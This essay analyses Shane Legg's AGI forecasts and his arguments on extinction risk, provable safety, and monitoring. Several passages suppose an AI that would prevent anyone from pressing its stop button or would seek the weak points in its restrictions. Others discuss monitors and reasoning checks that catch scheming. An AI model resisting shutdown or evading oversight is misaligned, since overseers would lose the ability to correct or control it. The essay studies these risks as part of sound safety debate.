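Legg expected supercomputers to reach about 10^18 operations per second, or one exaflop, by 2020. On LINPACK, the benchmark he had plotted, the fastest machine of 2020 was Japan's Fugaku, at about 0.44 exaflops. The American supercomputer Frontier passed one exaflop in 2022. His forecast was too high by a factor of about two, or about two years early, over a decade in which speeds grew several hundredfold.

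In his post of 31 December 2011, he added that he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all learned rather than programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including unfamiliar ones. At the end of 2019, there were separate learned systems for each of these abilities, but no single system combined them. Commenters on the forecast have since pointed to Gato, a neural network that DeepMind presented in 2022. Gato captioned images, held simple conversations, played video games and stacked blocks with a robot arm, but it was more than two years late and did not process sound. One commenter guessed that a team that really tried could have built a qualifying system in 2019.

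The interviewer in 2011 also asked Legg for a milestone after which he would expect human-level AI within five years. He answered that "we'll be getting close" once a machine can learn a really wide range of games from raw input, such as the picture on the screen, and transfer its understanding between games. DeepMind met part of the first condition in 2013 with a program that learned seven Atari games from the screen image, but it trained a separate network for each game, so nothing carried over. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* grades a tougher version of the milestone, a prediction that an AI could pick up a random game from the online store Steam and usually earn at least one achievement in it. The prediction was marked as failed because this still did not seem fully possible in 2025. Legg set no date for his milestone, so it cannot count as a miss, but it shows that he thought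 human-level AI would require transfer between games.

His guess about the cortex has proved more accurate than his list of techniques. The list included deep belief networks, liquid computation and slow feature analysis, but large language models, which have a different design, came to dominate. In Patel's podcast interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), Legg argued that these models fit the ideas in his thesis, because they are extremely good sequence predictors and AIXI is built around a sequence predictor. He said that such a predictor solves much of the problem, and that a general agent is another step. But he thought the models lacked search, which he considered necessary for real creativity, and a memory for specific events that lies between short-term and permanent memory.

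### Human level, minimal AGI and full AGI

In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a Google DeepMind podcast interview from December 2025, Legg distinguished minimal AGI from full AGI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things that people can typically do. He said it "could be one year, it could be five years" away, and guessed about two. Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* gives his odds of minimal AGI by 2028 as 50%, with full AGI arriving three to six years after minimal AGI.

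Legg also proposed a two-stage test for minimal AGI. The AI first attempts thousands of tasks on which testers know how people typically perform. If it fails any of them, it is not yet an AGI. A team that is allowed to examine the AI's inner workings then spends a month or two looking for something that people can typically do and the AI cannot. If the team finds nothing, the AI passes. In December 2025 Legg thought existing models would fail because they did not keep learning new skills, as a person does in a new job, and had trouble reasoning about pictures, such as judging which of two cars is bigger when one is further away. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing either weakness.

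In 2009 Legg wrote only of "roughly human level AGI" and predicted that sceptics would deny its arrival. Whether his forecast has slipped depends on which of these levels he meant. The date has barely moved if he meant minimal AGI, but it has moved from 2028 to the early 2030s if he meant AI that can do practically anything a human mind can, which is how TIME explains the term.

The word "roughly" suggests the lower level. But in 2011 Legg expected a human-level machine to be better than people at some things and worse at others, whereas a machine fails his present test if it is worse than typical people at even one cognitive task. Minimal AGI is therefore stricter about weaknesses than his old description, although it doesn't require exceptional ability. Legg's 2025 definition is the same one he gave Patel in 2023, when he also outlined the same test. But nothing he wrote in 2009 or 2011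 defines the target precisely enough to say that it has stayed the same.

Other forecasts have the same difficulty. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI for 2027 without defining it, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about whether anyone will be able to score such predictions. Google DeepMind was vaguer still about the date when it launched an institute in September 2026 to study what comes after AGI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the company said AGI is close.

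The Forecasting Research Institute did define its milestone when it polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in prediction, in April and May 2026. By Lee's account, the milestone was AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming the milestone is reached this century.

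This is much more demanding than minimal AGI, so the panel's dates do not directly contradict "50% by 2028". They are harder to reconcile with Legg's dates for full AGI. An AI that can match the greatest human scientists and composers should also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, yet Legg expects full AGI 13 to 19 years before the panel's median dates. The limit on cost might explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

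Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short record for judging forecasts that reach to 2050, and the panel could still be right if the last gaps in the models' abilities are the slowest to close.

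## Extinction risk and whether safety can be proved in advance

Legg thought even a small chance of super intelligent machines arriving justified preparing for them, so his case for worrying does not depend on his forecast dates. He wanted the preparation to start early because ethics tends to lag behind technology. People argued for centuries about gender and racial equality, for example, and in many parts of the world they still do.

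### From great ability to extinction

Legg never set out the whole argument for extinction in one place. Its parts come from the thesis of 2008, a talk in 2009 and the LessWrong interview of 2011:

1. A super intelligent machine can, by definition, achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments.
2. If such a machine decided to get rid of people, it would do so "pretty efficiently".
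3. Nobody will have a practical theory of how to make it safe by the time somebody can build it.
4. If companies and governments take fright late, they may start an arms race.

The first premise applies Legg's informal definition of intelligence to an extreme case, so a critic can dispute only whether anyone could build such a machine. The premise does not imply that the machine would be hostile. Legg quotes Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely, but thinks it may be too pessimistic. In his view, "power amplifies intention", and with careful preparation the same machine could bring an age of prosperity.

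The argument therefore needs a reason why the machine would want people gone, and Legg's early texts barely give one. Contributors to LessWrong who debated his views supplied one, arguing that few of the motives a mind could have include any concern for people, so a machine built without special attention to its motives will probably lack it. Others replied that nobody picks a mind at random, and that engineers already know a great deal about making programs do useful things. This knowledge is reassuring only if it also applies to systems that change as they learn, and neither side could show that it does.

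In the comments under the interview, one reader disputed the second premise, arguing that most super intelligent agents would keep some people alive because history has value. The reader said that humans set off a major transition in evolution, and that an AI that might one day meet aliens would want to study humans for clues to what aliens are like. When others pressed the point, the reader granted that people would shrink to "a tiny fraction of one percent of the ecosystem", which still means that almost everyone disappears. A machine might also be able to keep the information without keeping any people alive.

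### The Halloween scenario

Legg presented the third premise on 31 October 2009, on the last of 43 slides in his London talk. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, recorded what was on it. Legg made three assumptions about the early 2020s:

- Desktop computers that perform 10^15 operations per second, or one petaflop, will be widely available.
- AI researchers will have powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks, a type of neural network with many layers.
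- Scientists will understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

He concluded that many groups would be working on brain-like designs for AGI, and that some of those with promising results would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops of the day. The problem was that nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI, the project of designing AI that its makers can show to be safe for people before they build it. Wood describes the danger that an almost human-level algorithm might suddenly become superintelligent when somebody ran it on one of these supercomputers, with unpredictable results.

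Wood thought it would be very hard to shift effort from AGI to Friendly AI, because research goes on independently in many countries, and reckless to count on AGI taking longer. A commenter added that people can probably create Friendly AI only once they understand AGI, by which time it may be too late.

Legg was right that the early 2020s would bring no such theory, and there is still none in December 2026. The sudden jump in computing power did not happen in the way he described, because developers trained large language models on very large computers from the start. There was no nearly finished algorithm on a desktop that could be moved to a machine a thousand times faster.

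The fourth premise comes from Legg's answer in 2011 to a question about awareness of AI risk. He called awareness "too low", but thought that raising it could also do harm, because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start to race. He also thought that reducing the risk required "much more" money, but that money alone would achieve little and could make things worse. He saw culture as the main obstacle, and expected it to weaken as AI progressed and people began to expect human-level AI in their lifetimes. On this account, concern spreads because AGI is getting closer, which is also when the temptation to race is strongest.

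### What "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" refers to

The interviewer asked how likely human extinction was "as a result of badly done AI". Legg distinguished between extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and extinction within a million years. He thought humanity would probably die out eventually, and that technology would likely play a part. On extinction within a year, he said, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

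The two figures therefore assume that people have done AI badly, and they cover only a short period. Legg did not give the chance that people do it badly, which an overall probability would also require, so quoting "5% to 50%" as his overall probability of doom is a misreading. If that chance were one in five, his figures would contribute between 1% and 10% to the overall probability, and any chance of extinction in later years would add to that.

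Legg was also answering a narrower question than people usually suppose when he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". The interviewer had asked which danger of human extinction would most harm Legg's own long-term goals if nobody reduced it. Legg ranked an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens.

Legg thought prolonged suffering was quite unlikely. He expected a machine that decided to get rid of people to do so quickly, and he did not think anyone would deliberately design one to maximise suffering. The reader who expected an AI to preserve some humans also expected it to simulate or re-enact the run-up to super intelligence repeatedly. If that reader was right, extinction is less likely, but Legg's argument against prolonged suffering is also weaker, because it does not cover a machine that keeps people for its own purposes.

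### How the first AGI would improve

In his thesis, Legg expected somebody to build a much larger and more powerful machine shortly after the first credible demonstration of general intelligence. He then quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. Those machines could design better ones still, a process Good called an intelligence explosion.

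By 2011 Legg was less sure about the explosion. He suspected that people who understood the first AGI would scale it well beyond human level, and that the machine was likely to improve itself only after that. This second stage "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power. For example, a planner that has to do ten times the work for each further step it looks ahead gains only three steps from a computer a thousand times as fast. With returns like these, even the jump in the Halloween scenario would achieve little.

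If people do the first round of scaling, they can stop and examine the machine. Supporters of Friendly AI wanted proof of safety before anyone built the machine, rather than relying on that opportunity.

### Why strong predictors escape proof

Legg's theorems in chapter 5 of the thesis seem to put such a proof out of reach. They concern predictors, programs that guess the next bit of a sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. The argument has four steps:

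1. For every computable predictor, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every bit. A program can produce this sequence by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess, and such a program is only slightly longer than the predictor.
2. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to *n* bits. The sequence it always gets wrong must then be at least that complex. Since that sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, the predictor must itself have a complexity of about *n* or more.
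3. Now suppose that somebody could prove that a particular predictor has this ability. A search program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind and print the predictor it describes. The search program needs to contain only the axioms, some instructions and the number *n*. Even if *n* is a million, writing it down takes only a little over 20 bits.
4. A short program would then produce a predictor that is too complex for any short program to produce. This is a contradiction, so for large enough *n* there can be no such proof.

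Such predictors exist, but beyond some point their ability cannot be proved. Legg extended the result to agents, because an agent has to predict which rewards its actions will bring.

The difficulty comes only from sequences that take extremely long to compute. Legg proved that a single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the *n*th bit in fewer than 2^n steps. After seeing *n* bits, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(n+1) steps, keeps those that match the data so far, and uses the first of them in a fixed order to predict the next bit. At the thousandth bit, the limit of 2^n is more than 10^301 steps, far more than any real computer could perform.

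An AI for the physical world would therefore hardly need to predict the sequences that make the impossibility theorem true. Legg's result about the short predictor also proves that a specific program has a very general ability, but that program is far too slow to use. Engineers need to know how well a predictor can do with limited time and data, which Legg left open as a much harder problem.

### From ability to safety

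In 2006, Legg argued against Friendly AI on his blog. He thought he could sketch a proof that nobody could prove a powerful AI to be friendly, but the sketch was flawed. According to a later reader's reconstruction, a proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would include a proof that it is powerful, which is impossible for the kind of reason given in chapter 5 of Legg's 2008 thesis.

The same reader pointed out that a proof of safety does not have to establish ability. It can take the form "if this system is capable, it is safe", or it can hold however capable the system is. For example, if a program's answers pass through a filter that lets out only "yes" or "no", one can prove, without knowing how clever the program is, that nothing else ever comes out. A clever program might still do harm with well-chosen answers, but the example shows that a system's safety is not necessarily unprovable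 just because its ability is.

The obstacle to a useful proof is the difficulty of saying exactly what "safe for people" means when a machine acts in a world that nobody can fully describe. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proved that certain idealised agents that can read each other's code will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. A blogger who used Legg's theorem to argue against Friendly AI in 2016 replied that this was still far from a proof about a full AGI. That is fair, but chapter 5 does not show that such a proof is impossible.

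Safety may also not require proof. Nobody has proved that a laptop will not burst into flames, and engineers make bridges safe by designing them for, say, 1.5 times the expected load. This kind of margin works less well for an AI, because an intelligent system pursuing a goal might look for the weakest part of its restrictions.

### Whether safety can wait for AGI

The 2011 interviewer asked Legg whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they attempted AGI. He called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was, how to measure it or how a human-level AI would work, so he did not see how they could make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth considering, but he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

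One reader objected that understanding AGI is different from trying to build it, and suggested that researchers could study a range of designs, verify that the range is safe, and only then explore within it. This is a good answer if people can learn enough about a design without building it. Legg had reason to doubt that they could, because his theorems had led him to expect mainly experimental work. Large language models support his doubt, since their developers have often discovered what a model can do only after training it.

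Legg had already proposed an alternative in his 2009 post *Funding safe AGI*. His impression was that the Singularity Institute trusted only a centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct design. He compared this to betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it would almost certainly fail. He wanted an organisation with several teams working on AGI while it developed general ideas about safety in the background. Once one team began to make serious progress, the organisation would shift its focus to making that team's design as safe as possible.

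A LessWrong contributor who shared his doubts about formalising safety first put the choice as a comparison of two products:

$$P(G\mid W,F)\,P(W\mid F)\quad\text{against}\quad P(G\mid W,O)\,P(W\mid O)$$

F means that a well-meaning team formalises safety first, and O means that it takes some other promising route. W means that the team wins the race to build an AI strong enough to protect people from later ones, and G means that its AI leads to a good outcome. The contributor thought that formalising safety first made the team many orders of magnitude less likely to win. If the team won by the other route, the contributor put the chance of a good outcome above 1%, because of safeguards such as confinement, stop buttons and human supervision.

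Suppose the route that formalises safety wins one race in 10,000, and every win ends well. Suppose the other route wins half the time, and 1% of its wins end well. The first route then gives a good outcome in 0.01% of cases and the second in 0.5%, which is 50 times as many.

Opponents answered that safeguards would fail against a capable machine with a goal, because it would prevent anyone from pressing the stop button. If only one win in a million on the second route ends well, formalising safety first becomes 200 times better. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on how well ordinary safeguards would hold, and nobody had good evidence about that.

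The main advantage of Legg's plan is that it lets safety researchers work on a real design. Its weakness is that by the time one team makes serious progress, its rivals may be close behind, and that is when the team would lose the most by stopping to make its design safe. Legg had warned in his thesis that it would be too late to think the issues through once intelligent machines seemed very likely to appear soon. Background safety work would help, but his organisation would have had no control over teams it did not fund.

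### Legg's views on safety since 2015

After Google bought DeepMind, its founders continued to say publicly that safety mattered. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) said that everyone should be thinking very seriously about the safety and ethics of AI.

In *System Two Safety*, Legg (2023) suggested that the best way to build a safe AGI might be "to do the obvious thing". He wanted it to be at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person, though he accepted that developers should aim higher. This standard does not require a mathematical proof.

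In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a paper on technical AGI safety. Its post about the approach (Google DeepMind, 2025) described monitors that check an AI's actions and reject or flag for review any they are unsure are safe. The company was also developing a training method intended to keep an AI's long-term plans understandable to people. Legg, who leads the company's AGI Safety Council, said in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) that no single step would make everything fine, and that the technology "can and should be regulated". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2025) that the company was making an "admirable effort" but that much more was needed.

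Such monitoring requires an existing system, so it suits Legg's 2009 plan much better than it suits proof in advance. In September 2026 he took on a more public role as managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and its effects. He wrote its launch essay with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Constantin reports that they named cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, along with a possible "loss of control in future self-improving systems". Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, quotes their view that society needs "broad-based intellectual discussion and debate" to reach a consensus. In 2011 Legg had expected the culture to change once people took AGI seriously, and in 2026 he told the Financial Times that this was happening.

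Another of the institute's first essays, by the Google DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, is relevant to both sides of the argument about waiting. Current models write out part of their reasoning in words, which lets people check it for scheming and deception. Nobody could have developed this check in 2009, because no such models existed. But according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shah and Dragan see a worrying decline in transparency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They warn that competition may weaken companies' incentive to improve transparency, and they think regulation could help.

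Legg told the Financial Times that AI's capabilities were advancing "very, very fast" and must not grow faster than safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called on the industry to slow the release of its most advanced models without stopping research altogether. Legg called the idea "worth considering" but said people still had to discuss how to carry it out.
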